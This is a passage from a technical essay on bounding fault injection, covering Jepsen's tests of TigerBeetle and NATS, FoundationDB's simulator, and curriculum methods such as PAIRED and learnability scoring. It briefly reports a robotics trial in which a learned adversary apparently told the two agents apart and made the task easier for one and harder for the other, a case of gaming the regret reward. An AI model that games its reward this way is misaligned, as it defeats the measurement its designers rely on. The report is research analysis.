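Each TigerBeetle replica keeps its data in one file, divided into zones at predictable positions, so Jepsen could target specific zones. It flipped single bits, overwrote chunks with other chunks to imitate misdirected writes, and restored old versions of chunks to imitate lost writes. Kingsbury spread this damage in two ways.

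The simpler way was to damage only a minority of replicas. In a six-replica cluster, TigerBeetle can acknowledge a write once three replicas have it. Damaging two replicas therefore leaves at least one copy intact, but damaging three could destroy every copy.

The other way was to damage every replica, but in different places. In a cluster of three, one replica might lose chunks 1, 4, 7 and 10 while the next loses chunks 2, 5 and 8. Kingsbury calls this a helical fault. Since up-to-date replicas have nearly identical files, every chunk stays intact on two of the three.

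TigerBeetle recovered from minority damage in almost every part of the file, and in some zones it needed only one surviving copy. It also recovered from helical faults everywhere except in the log. The log is a ring buffer, and replicas that have fallen behind may have their newest entry at a different position from the others. Helical damage often hit the newest entry on a majority of replicas, and the cluster then never recovered. In the six-replica example, four damaged log entries could prevent recovery, even though the cluster could recover from 30 damaged blocks elsewhere.

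Kingsbury reports this as a limitation rather than a bug. But TigerBeetle says that a cluster with a corrupted log stays available unless the data is corrupted on every replica. Taken literally, that promise covers helical damage to the log, so either the promise is too broad or the database fails a fair test.

A replica stops working permanently if all four copies of its superblock, a critical record it needs at startup, revert to an older version. TigerBeetle considers this outside its failure model. Kingsbury agrees, because the database writes the copies one after another and reads them back, which makes such an accident very unlikely. This seems a better reason to exclude a fault than the vendor's word alone.

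A tester can also break the failure model while trying to repair damage. Jepsen often damaged a replica's file beyond repair, and the only remedy at the time was to reformat the replica and let it copy the data back. Suppose two of three replicas hold a write, and the tester reformats one of those two. The blank replica and the one that never received the write now form a majority that can continue without the write. One of Kingsbury's runs lost five acknowledged transfers this way. TigerBeetle has since added a safe recovery command.

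### What TigerBeetle's simulator had missed

Kingsbury found two safety bugs and seven crashes. Some of the crashes came from corruption smaller than any that TigerBeetle's simulator, the VOPR, had tried. Parts of TigerBeetle's file contain padding, unused space filled with zeros. The checksums don't cover the padding, but the code crashed if it wasn't zero. The VOPR corrupted whole sectors, so the checksum failed and triggered a normal repair before the code checked the padding. When Jepsen flipped a single bit in the padding, the checksum passed and the replica crashed. Testing severe faults therefore doesn't replace testing mild ones. The developers added single-byte errors to the VOPR, which then reproduced the bugs.

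The more serious safety bug did not involve faults, so no change to the fault budget would have helped find it. Searches on two or more fields sometimes left out matching records, even in a healthy cluster. Four of TigerBeetle's own test programs ran queries, and two of those combined several fields. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that in the data these two generated, the records matching a query always sat next to each other in every index. The database therefore never had to skip ahead in one index to catch up with another, and the bug was in the code that does this. Tests with random records and a detailed model of the correct answers exposed it easily.

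Kingsbury also found that losing one replica could make the database extremely slow. In one test of a three-replica cluster, request latency rose from 1–50 milliseconds to roughly a hundred seconds and stayed there for almost a thousand seconds, until the replica restarted. The primary passed each write around a ring of replicas, so one dead replica delayed writes to those after it. A cluster this slow still satisfies liveness, which only requires requests to finish eventually, so a useful test needs a deadline based on what users would tolerate. TigerBeetle later added performance tests to its simulator and largely fixed the problem.

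Some code was outside the simulation. Two of the seven crashes were in the Java client, and TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) says the simulator doesn't cover the code connecting the database to individual programming languages. The simulator also replaces the real network and storage code. The faults it injects can lag behind the stated failure model. TigerBeetle's *February in TigerLand* (2025) lists misdirected writes among the faults the database is meant to survive, and reports that the developers had only just added a specific test for them.

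### NATS and the vendor's guarantee

NATS is a system for passing messages between programs. Its JetStream component stores messages on several servers, and according to its documentation, a stream with five replicas can tolerate losing two at once. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) therefore corrupted files on only a minority of servers.

Unlike a lost server, a corrupted one may keep running and spread its errors. But a server that detects corruption can shut itself down, which turns the fault into one that the guarantee covers. This works well for flipped bits, which checksums catch reliably. It is less clear whether it works for truncated files, another fault that Jepsen injected, because a shortened log can look like an intact older one.

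JetStream lost data within this limit. In one run it lost 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages. In another, single-bit errors on two servers caused three servers, including one with undamaged files, to lose up to 78% of the acknowledged messages. When a different kind of file was corrupted, a damaged server became the cluster's leader, wrongly treated the stream as orphaned, and deleted its copy of the data. A second damaged server did the same, and the stream stayed unavailable for the rest of the test.

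Kingsbury then simulated power failures. JetStream acknowledged messages immediately but, by default, flushed them to disk only every two minutes. A power failure across the cluster lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages. NATS engineers replied that most customers run each server in a separate availability zone, which makes simultaneous failures less likely. So Kingsbury looked for the smallest failure that would lose data and found that cutting power to one server was enough if messages were also delayed.

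Suppose the leader of a three-server cluster and one follower hold a new message only in memory, and the leader acknowledges it. The follower then loses power and restarts without the message. If the leader is now slow or cut off, the follower and the third server form a majority and can continue without the message. A cluster that flushed each message to disk before acknowledging it would have survived the same faults. Kingsbury reproduced the loss in tests, along with a lasting mismatch between the messages on different servers.

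These results show why a stated guarantee is a good limit on the faults a test injects. A vendor can't dismiss a failure as unfair if it promised to survive the faults that caused it. But the guarantee must be achievable. NATS's documentation also says that the system must "always be available", which is impossible for a database that gives consistent answers during a network split. A tester who used that statement as the limit would report unsolvable episodes as bugs.

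### FoundationDB's check before each kill

FoundationDB is a distributed database whose simulator helped inspire TigerBeetle's. Its simulator checks each proposed kill against the current state of the cluster, rather than choosing a healthy core in advance (see the source code in *sim2.cpp*).

When a test tries to kill a machine, the simulator lists which of the database's processes would still be running and which would be dead, including those lost earlier. A function then uses both lists to check whether the cluster could survive. If it could not, the simulator can replace the kill with something milder, such as a reboot. Some processes are protected, and an attempt to kill a machine that hosts one normally becomes a reboot too. The same check applies to killing a whole data centre.

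This is more flexible than a fixed crash limit, because the number of crashes allowed depends on which machines have already failed and what each was doing. But someone has to write the survival function correctly. If it wrongly classes a survivable kill as fatal, the simulator will never test that kill, and nothing will appear to be wrong.

Tests can also override the check. One of FoundationDB's recovery tests forces the loss of two data centres to test emergency recovery after a disaster. According to a comment in the code, without the override some processes could survive and partially complete a recovery, which would break the simulation.

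Faults that end by themselves need fewer limits. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes an informal contest among FoundationDB engineers to find the most effective pattern of failures. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then restores them one by one in a random order. The cluster should always recover because all the connections come back. The pattern is still especially good at exposing rare bugs.

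### Correlated failures and fixed limits

Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, object to designing for at most *f* failures. Like Keidar and Marzullo, they point out that machines differ in reliability and often fail together. They add that reliability changes with age and software updates, and that the number of failures can always exceed *f*, so no system is completely safe or live.

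They calculate the reliability of Raft, a widely used consensus protocol. A three-machine cluster needs two working machines. If each machine fails with probability 1%, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so the cluster is 99.97% reliable. A nine-machine cluster is equally reliable when each machine fails with probability 8%.

A fixed count can also hide useful differences. PBFT, a protocol for Byzantine faults, tolerates one faulty machine whether the cluster has four machines or five. But with a 1% failure rate, the fifth machine raises the probability of safety from 99.94% to 99.9990% and slightly lowers the probability of liveness.

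These calculations by Frank and colleagues assume that failures are independent, so they don't account for correlated failures. The researchers consider correlated failures very important but describe modelling them as an open challenge.

A bounded fault search can include correlated failures. FoundationDB's simulator can propose killing an entire data centre as a single event, then check whether the cluster would survive. FoundationDB's *Fault Tolerance* says that the database avoids putting copies of the same data on machines that tend to fail together. TigerBeetle recommends placing six replicas with three cloud providers, two at each, and guarantees that the cluster will survive the loss of any one provider. It says only that the cluster will "likely" survive one more failure, probably because the three remaining replicas can acknowledge writes but cannot complete a view change, which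 needs four replicas to ensure that at least one of them holds the latest write.

Some failures that affect every machine are also survivable. If all five NATS servers lose power and later restart, a system that flushes messages to disk before acknowledging them should lose none. A limit of two failures would forbid this test, even though it is fair. Whether the data survives matters more than how many machines fail, which is only a rough guide to survival.

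Other common causes are harder to accommodate. TigerBeetle's replicas run the same code and store identical files, so they can repair each other block by block. But a software bug could write the same wrong data to all six replicas. Minority and helical damage both leave an intact copy, so neither would represent this fault. A tester could still inject it, but could fairly require only that the database detect the problem and stop.

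A strict limit on faults remains useful because a system that fails under it should have been able to recover. Colyer's *Redundancy does not imply fault tolerance* summarises a study of distributed storage systems that injected one fault into one block on one machine at a time. The researchers chose this limit to give the systems "maximum recovery leeway", and they still found bugs.

The 99.97% figure for Raft counts every case with at least two working machines as a success, which is valid only if the software implements the protocol correctly. JetStream also uses Raft, and it lost half its messages in a run where a majority of the servers had undamaged files. Failure-rate estimates can show how often a cluster will exceed its fault limit, but testing within that limit is needed to show whether the cluster works the rest of the time.

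## PAIRED: scoring environments by regret

FoundationDB's simulator can block a fatal kill because an engineer wrote a function that checks whether the cluster would survive it. Researchers who train agents often have no such function. They can list what may vary in an environment, such as the positions of a maze's walls, without knowing which combinations leave the task solvable. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced the check with a second agent that attempts every environment. The adversary earns a reward only if this second agent does better than the agent in training.

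PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. Its experiments used small neural networks in mazes and a simulated robot. Later methods have beaten its results, but its scoring rule has lasted longer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents PAIRED as a forerunner of the programs that now build training environments for language models.

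### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis and colleagues called the general problem unsupervised environment design. A designer supplies an environment with some features left open, called free parameters, and a program sets them to suit the agent's current abilities. In a maze, the free parameters are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Free parameters can also change at every time step, so a fault schedule fits the definition.

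Domain randomisation draws the environment's parameters at random, regardless of how well the agent is doing. Minimax training searches for the environment in which the agent scores lowest. PAIRED searches for the one with the highest regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score.

Each method corresponds to an older rule for making decisions without knowing the probabilities, and Dennis and colleagues use small examples to show how the rules differ. Suppose there are two environments, and only the first is winnable. Policy A scores 0 in both. Policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Choosing by worst score favors A, because 0 is better than −1, even though B wins the only winnable environment. Choosing by largest regret favors B, because A falls 100 short of the best score in the first environment, while B falls only 1 short in the second. A single unwinnable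 environment can therefore make worst-case training favor the worse policy, even if the better policy scores only slightly lower there.

Averages can also favor a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. Suppose success means scoring at least 75. One policy scores 75 in all five environments, while another scores 100 in four and 0 in the fifth. The second has the higher average, 80, even though it fails in one environment.

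### How the three players train

The adversary builds the environments. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same environments and serves as the reference solver.

Write θ for one setting of the free parameters and U(π, θ) for the score of policy π in that environment. The exact regret of π is

Regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

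Finding the best possible policy for every new environment would usually take far too long, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score as a substitute. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times, separately.
3. The program takes the antagonist's best score and subtracts the protagonist's average score. This is the estimated regret.
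4. The adversary receives the estimate as its reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to build similar environments if the reward was high.
5. The antagonist trains to increase the regret and the protagonist to reduce it. In some of the experiments, both simply trained on their ordinary maze scores.

Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the best run with the average gave a less noisy reward. This comparison also suits the antagonist's role as a reference solver, because one successful run proves that an environment is winnable.

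The estimate can be positive even if the antagonist is no better than the protagonist. Suppose both succeed half the time, a success scores 0.8, and each makes four attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so its expected best score is 0.75. The protagonist's expected average is 0.4, so the estimated regret is 0.35. The adversary therefore gets some reward for environments that the agents solve inconsistently. This reward probably helps in training, but it doesn't measure the gap in skill.

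### Random choice, minimax and regret on three mazes

In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and one that doesn't scores 0. With a limit of 250 steps, a 25-step solution scores 0.91 and a 100-step solution scores 0.64. The scores below are invented but follow this rule.

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | Chance under random choice | Adversary's reward under minimax | Adversary's reward under regret |
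|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1/3 | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1/3 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing mazes at random uses a third of the training on a maze the protagonist has nearly mastered and another third on a walled-off maze that is impossible to solve. A minimax adversary learns to build the walled-off maze because it yields the adversary's highest reward, 0, while an adversary rewarded for regret learns to build the hard but solvable maze.

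PAIRED needs no explicit rule against impossible mazes. Every agent scores zero in them, so the adversary's reward, which is the difference between the antagonist's and protagonist's scores, is also zero. The adversary isn't penalized for building an impossible maze, but it gets more reward for one where the antagonist outscores the protagonist. If the protagonist matched the antagonist in every maze, all mazes would yield about zero reward and the adversary would have no incentive to avoid impossible ones.

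The argument also assumes that all failures score the same. Suppose the task is a form with five fields, one of them impossible to fill in, and each agent gets 0.2 for each correct field. If the antagonist fills in four correctly and the protagonist one, the regret is 0.6 for a task that neither could complete. A fault search that gives partial credit could reward unsolvable episodes, unless it calculates regret from complete successes only.

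The speed bonus also puts the mazes in a useful order, from easy to hard. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, consider a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that always scores zero. With the antagonist's scores above, the easy maze has a regret of 0.91 and the hard one 0.64, so the adversary does best by starting with the easy maze. Once the protagonist has learned to solve it, the hard maze has the higher regret.

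### What holds at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium that meets one further condition. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The further condition is that the adversary and the antagonist could not increase the regret by changing their strategies together. The two then count as one player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the result follows from the minimax theorem.

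The extra condition excludes a plausible way for training to get stuck. Suppose some mazes have a locked door and a key, and neither agent has learned to use keys. The adversary gains nothing by building such a maze, since both agents would fail it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to use keys, since no maze requires them. The result can be a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist fails every maze that needs a key. Without the extra condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is true in these mazes because both fail.

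Another theorem shows that, under two assumptions, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret never fails a winnable environment. The first is that every score counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. The second is that some single policy succeeds in every winnable environment. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas failing a winnable environment gives a regret of at least the gap, so a policy that fails one can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

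The single-policy assumption applies the stronger sense of "solvable" to the winnable environments. It fails in the example where one of two tools is broken and the agent has time for only one call. No agent can always pick the working tool there, so some regret is irreducible.

The maze scores don't satisfy the assumption about the gap either. Successes score from 0.1 to almost 1, so the slowest success is only 0.1 better than a failure. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret might give up on a maze whose fastest solution scores 0.2 if that made it quicker elsewhere. Scoring every success as 1 would satisfy the assumption but remove the speed bonus that makes the adversary start with easy mazes.

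Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Three networks that learn at the same time may keep changing in response to each other or settle on something worse.

### The maze and robot experiments

The mazes were grids of 15 × 15 squares with a wall around the edge, which left 169 squares to fill. The adversary placed the start, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls. The agents saw only a 5 × 5 area and the direction they were facing, so they had to explore. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a minimax adversary, and a version of minimax that used several adversaries and agents. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

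Dennis and colleagues tracked solvability by the length of the shortest path from start to goal, counting it as zero if there was no path. Under PAIRED, the average path grew longer during training, and so did the paths in mazes that the agents could solve. Neither happened with the other methods. The average is an imperfect measure of solvability, because an average of 10 could mean that every maze had a path of length 10 or that half had a path of length 20 and half had none. They do not report the percentage of mazes that were solvable.

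They then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by a person, with ten attempts for each seed. All the methods did well on the simplest tests, although minimax was weaker in a maze with 50 randomly placed walls. On the Labyrinth test, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, minimax agents in 10% and agents trained on random mazes in none. On the harder Maze test, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. That 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

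The results depended on how the adversary built its mazes. In an alternative design, the adversary went through the grid square by square, placing the start, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that such an adversary mostly builds impossible mazes before it is trained. If neither agent ever succeeds, every maze has zero regret and the adversary cannot learn which changes would help.

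This is a hypothesis, and the number of walls doesn't obviously support it. An adversary choosing at random would place a little over 40 walls in either design. In the square-by-square design, though, placing the start or the goal again moves it, so both would usually end up close together near the last square, which could also explain the short paths. Dennis and colleagues conclude from their hypothesis that the adversary's options should be chosen so that even random choices often produce a feasible environment, which seems sensible either way. In a fault search, this could mean starting with one or two faults rather than letting every component fail independently half the time.

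The robot experiment was closer to fault injection, because the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot at every time step while the robot tried to hop forward. The adversary's maximum force rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it kept the robot's score at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary left the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

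In that experiment, the adversary chose its forces without seeing the robot's state, and the protagonist and antagonist received the same forces. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes another robotics trial in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance during the run. Training failed. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents, and it made the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. The researchers never established how, but the agents may have begun to move differently, which would have let the adversary identify them from their positions.

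The antagonist's success then did not show that the protagonist's task was solvable, because the two faced different conditions. A fault search can avoid this by fixing the fault schedule before either agent starts and using it for both. If a fault has to depend on what the agent does, as in "the third call to the search tool fails", the same rule should apply to both agents.

### Web pages and a difficulty budget

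*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to filling in web forms. An agent received instructions such as a departure date and a destination, and had to enter each item in the right field. The adversary built the websites from 40 kinds of element, including text boxes, menus and shopping carts. It could also choose SKIP, which added no element.

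The original PAIRED failed to learn. Early in training the two agents had almost the same scores, so the regret was close to zero and told the adversary very little. Gur and colleagues made two changes. The first was to treat whichever agent did better on a website as the antagonist for that website. If the agents score R₁ and R₂, the new estimate is

max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂),

which equals half the absolute difference between the scores and so is never negative. They called this version Flexible PAIRED. It improved the results on websites, but Dennis and colleagues had already tried the same idea in mazes, where it did worse than a fixed antagonist. They suggested that the adversary and the antagonist can no longer coordinate if the antagonist keeps changing.

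The second change was a difficulty budget, which adds this term to the quantity that the adversary's training minimises:

R × Σ log P(SKIP).

R is the better agent's score, and the sum covers all the choices the adversary makes while building the site. Training lowers the probability of SKIP when R is positive, so the adversary adds more elements, and raises it when R is negative, so the sites become simpler. The adversary therefore gets useful feedback even when both agents fail and the regret is zero.

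The researchers tested the agents on five kinds of website that had not appeared in training, each at four levels of difficulty. With both changes, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on some tasks at the easiest level. Jaques and Dennis report an overall success rate of 75%, about four times that of the strongest competing curriculum.

A follow-up paper, *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), stated the budget more simply. An adversary that uses *N* out of a possible *N*max elements gains *N*/*N*max if the best agent scores above a success threshold, loses the same amount if that agent scores below a failure threshold, and gets nothing in between. A fault search could count faults the same way. An adversary that used four faults out of a maximum of ten would gain 0.4 if the better agent succeeded and lose 0.4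 if both agents failed. It would then use few faults at first and add more as the agents improved.

The new method succeeded on 92–98% of attempts across the five kinds of website, compared with 6–20% for PAIRED. It solved 45% of mazes with several subtasks, such as finding a key and opening a door, while PAIRED solved 16%. The test websites used the same kinds of element as the training sites, which probably made them easier. On sites assembled from elements of real web pages, success ranged from 9% to 63%.

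The difficulty budget did not have to keep these websites solvable, because whenever the adversary added a field, the program also added the matching information to the agent's instructions. When both agents failed, the site was therefore always solvable but too hard for them at the time. The budget would have responded to an impossible site in the same way, by making the next site simpler. Gur and colleagues report in the 2022 paper that, in preliminary tests, the budget did not suit tasks with an unreachable goal.

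The PAIRED paper also identifies a case where even exact regret is a poor guide. Suppose every task is solvable and the only reward is 1 for finishing. The best achievable score is then always 1, so maximising regret is the same as minimising the protagonist's score. The adversary can do this by making tasks longer and longer. An agent that explores at random becomes exponentially less likely to finish as the number of steps grows, and it may never get a first success to learn from. Excluding impossible tasks is therefore not enough to produce a good curriculum.

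### When the antagonist fails too

PAIRED's protection against unsolvable environments depends on how capable its antagonist is. Zero regret can mean that both agents solve an environment equally well, that no agent could solve it, or that it is solvable but the antagonist hasn't learned how. Regret doesn't distinguish the last two cases, so the adversary learns to avoid both, and the agents may never train on environments from which they could learn a new skill.

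Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested this in mazes with keys and locked doors. Most randomly generated mazes had a route that avoided the door, but in a few the agent had to fetch the key first. PAIRED got stuck much as in the locked-door example above, and the protagonist did extremely poorly on test mazes that required a key.

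Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED did about as well as random generation even in ordinary mazes. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that PAIRED agents succeeded 24% of the time across 12 test mazes, compared with 64% for agents trained with a method that generates mazes at random and replays the most useful ones. The advantage over random mazes that Dennis and colleagues found evidently depends on the setup.

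Mediratta and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the adversary settling too early on a narrow range of designs. They rewarded all three players for keeping some randomness in their choices and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. These changes raised the average to 59%.

A capable antagonist can also cause problems. In a car-racing game, the antagonist learned to drive simple tracks while the protagonist did not. These tracks had high regret, so the adversary kept producing them. After five million steps of training, the protagonist still could not drive a simple round track. The antagonist had shown that every track was winnable, but the protagonist rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. Adding randomness and having the two agents imitate each other solved this problem too.

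*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the reference solver by giving it a hint. One language model writes an environment as a computer program, together with a hint, and then attempts it 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is the difference between the two average scores. If the model fails even with the hint, the environment earns nothing for regret. The solver no longer has to discover every new skill alone, though a poor hint could still make a solvable environment look impossible. In the environment designer's reward, 60% of the weight goes to keeping the agent's success rate near one half rather than to regret.

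For a fault search, the obvious hint to give a second agent is the fault schedule. An agent that knows which tools will fail, and when, is more likely to find a route that still works if one exists, though its success would prove the episode solvable only in the weaker sense.

### A reward compared with a fixed limit

PAIRED's adversary can build an impossible maze at any time, and it probably builds many before it learns what earns a reward. Each one uses up attempts by two agents. Molly's search avoids this waste from the first episode because it can never exceed its fixed limits, which work just as well if the agents perform poorly.

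But someone has to write the limit, and for an unfamiliar environment this may require knowing in advance what is solvable. PAIRED needs only a score and a second agent, and the difficulty rises as the agents improve. It can also be combined with limits. The maze adversary could place at most 50 walls, the robot's opponent started with a tenth of its final strength, and the web adversary could build only solvable sites.

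Regret has a more serious drawback when it is used for testing rather than training, because it misses bugs that the protagonist and antagonist share. In TigerBeetle's log-repair bug, a replica kept requesting entries from replicas that lacked them. If a second copy of the database had served as the antagonist, it would have stalled in the same way, so the regret would have been zero and a search guided by regret would have moved on. The fixed rule in TigerBeetle's liveness mode counted the stall as a bug even though no other program had shown how to avoid it.

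## After PAIRED: cheaper estimates of regret and where they go wrong

PAIRED needs a second agent, the antagonist, to estimate regret, so every environment requires two sets of attempts. Its adversary also learns slowly. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the adversary must set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it gets any feedback, and that the feedback keeps shifting because both agents are still learning. Many later methods use neither an antagonist nor a trained adversary. They generate environments at random, score each one, and train the agent on those with the highest scores.

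The best known of these methods is Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). A level is one environment with all its free parameters set, such as a maze or a task with a particular fault schedule. PLR keeps a buffer of high-scoring levels. Some of the time it tries the agent on a new random level, which enters the buffer if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring level there. The rest of the time it trains the agent on a level from the buffer. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PLR can match PAIRED's guarantee on worst-case regret at equilibrium, provided that the score is exact regret and the agent learns only from replayed levels. Training only on replayed levels also improved results in their experiments, even though the agent learned from less data. A later method, ACCEL, creates some of its new levels by making small random changes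 to old ones that scored well.

Without an antagonist, these programs have to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts.

### Three scores and what they give an impossible level

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often include a value function V(s), a network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from situation s onward. Two common scores compare this prediction with the reward the agent actually collected.

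Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far a run exceeded the agent's predictions. The surprise at step *t* is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. From each step, PVL adds up the surprises to the end of the run, giving less weight to distant ones. It replaces negative totals with zero and averages over the *T* steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0).

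The parameter λ helps set how quickly the weights fall. An impossible level never ends better than the agent predicted, so its PVL is close to zero. It can be slightly positive if the prediction rises partway through, for example when a promising corridor comes into view, and falls only many steps later.

MaxMC, short for maximum Monte Carlo, uses R_max, the highest score the agent has ever obtained on the level:

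MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

If every failure scores zero, an impossible level has R_max = 0. Its MaxMC score is negative while the agent's value estimates for the level are positive, and rises to zero as those estimates fall to zero.

Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on the level. Computing it doesn't require a value function. The factor *p* measures how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* measures how much it can still improve. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero on an impossible level.

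All three scores therefore steer training away from impossible levels without anybody identifying them. But they also steer it away from solvable levels that the agent never solves, because the agent's record of attempts looks the same whether a level is impossible or just too hard for it, and learnability is zero for both. Rare successes are easy to miss too, since a level that the agent solves 5% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in ten attempts.

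A zero can also mean that the agent wasn't pursuing the goal. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write levels for Craftax, a survival game. Craftax gives many small rewards, such as for gathering food, and an agent could collect those while ignoring the level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected reward from the ordinary game. In a fault search, a simple precaution is to check that the agent can complete the task when no faults are injected before treating a zero as evidence about the fault schedule.

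### Why the estimates favor mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the scores on a simulated robot that had to drive around obstacles to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside half-learned ones. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the true regret on a solvable level is 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with the success rate moves opposite to regret.

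The effect on training was large. The researchers recorded which levels each method kept in its buffer, averaged over training.

| Method | Agent's average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

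The first four methods spent most of their training on levels the robot could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect this happened because the robot sees little of its surroundings and so predicts value poorly. To see how this could happen, suppose success earns 1 and the agent succeeds 70% of the time across a large group of levels that look alike, so it predicts 0.7 on all of them until the outcome is known. With γ and λ set to 1, four of those levels get the following scores.

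| Level | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |

PVL is highest on the mastered level because every run there scores higher than the agent predicted. MaxMC can't distinguish the mastered level from the half-learned one. If the agent instead predicted its true success rate on each level, PVL would equal p(1 − p), and MaxMC would equal 1 − p on any level it had solved at least once. So the formulas are reasonable, but the agent's predictions aren't accurate enough for them. Fault injection probably makes this worse, since an agent usually can't see a fault until it runs into it, and episodes with very different fault schedules begin identically.

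Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability directly. By default, their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and repeats this every 50 training updates. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels, particularly on the solvable levels each agent found hardest. The extra attempts added only about four minutes to a 42-minute training run, because the simulator could run thousands of levels in parallel. They would take far longer with a language-model agent that needs minutes for each task.

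The researchers also tried the true regret, 1 − p, on levels they had already confirmed were solvable, and it did about as well as learnability. When they allowed impossible levels too, the same formula did poorly because an impossible level scores 1, the maximum.

Removing impossible and mastered levels accounts for only part of learnability's advantage. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 beat the older methods but did worse than scoring levels by p(1 − p). Moving the score's peak from a 50% success rate to 60% helped slightly, but moving it to 99% gave poor results.

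### Newer estimates

Two papers from 2026 adapt these scores to other settings. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that no score was best at every scale. PVL could lag with a small set of driving scenarios and improved as the set grew, while scores based on success rates worked at all scales. *Frontier Learning* (2026) trains language models on reasoning problems and estimates regret from *n* attempts at each problem instead of from a value function. If any attempt succeeds, the estimated regret is 1 minus the success rate. If none does, it is zero, so unsolvable problems score zero. A problem solved once in 16 attempts scores 0.94, whereas its learnability would be 0.06. The estimate therefore gives more weight to hard problems but also to lucky guesses, although averaging over many problems from the same generator should reduce the effect of luck.

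*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that PVL captures only the part of regret due to errors in the value function. It adds a second term, the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. After the same number of training updates, agents trained with TRACED solved 22% more of the test mazes than ACCEL's, for about 6% more computing time. The new term could be risky in a fault search, because a broken tool that returns random text never becomes predictable. An episode could therefore keep a high score even if the fault had made it impossible to solve.

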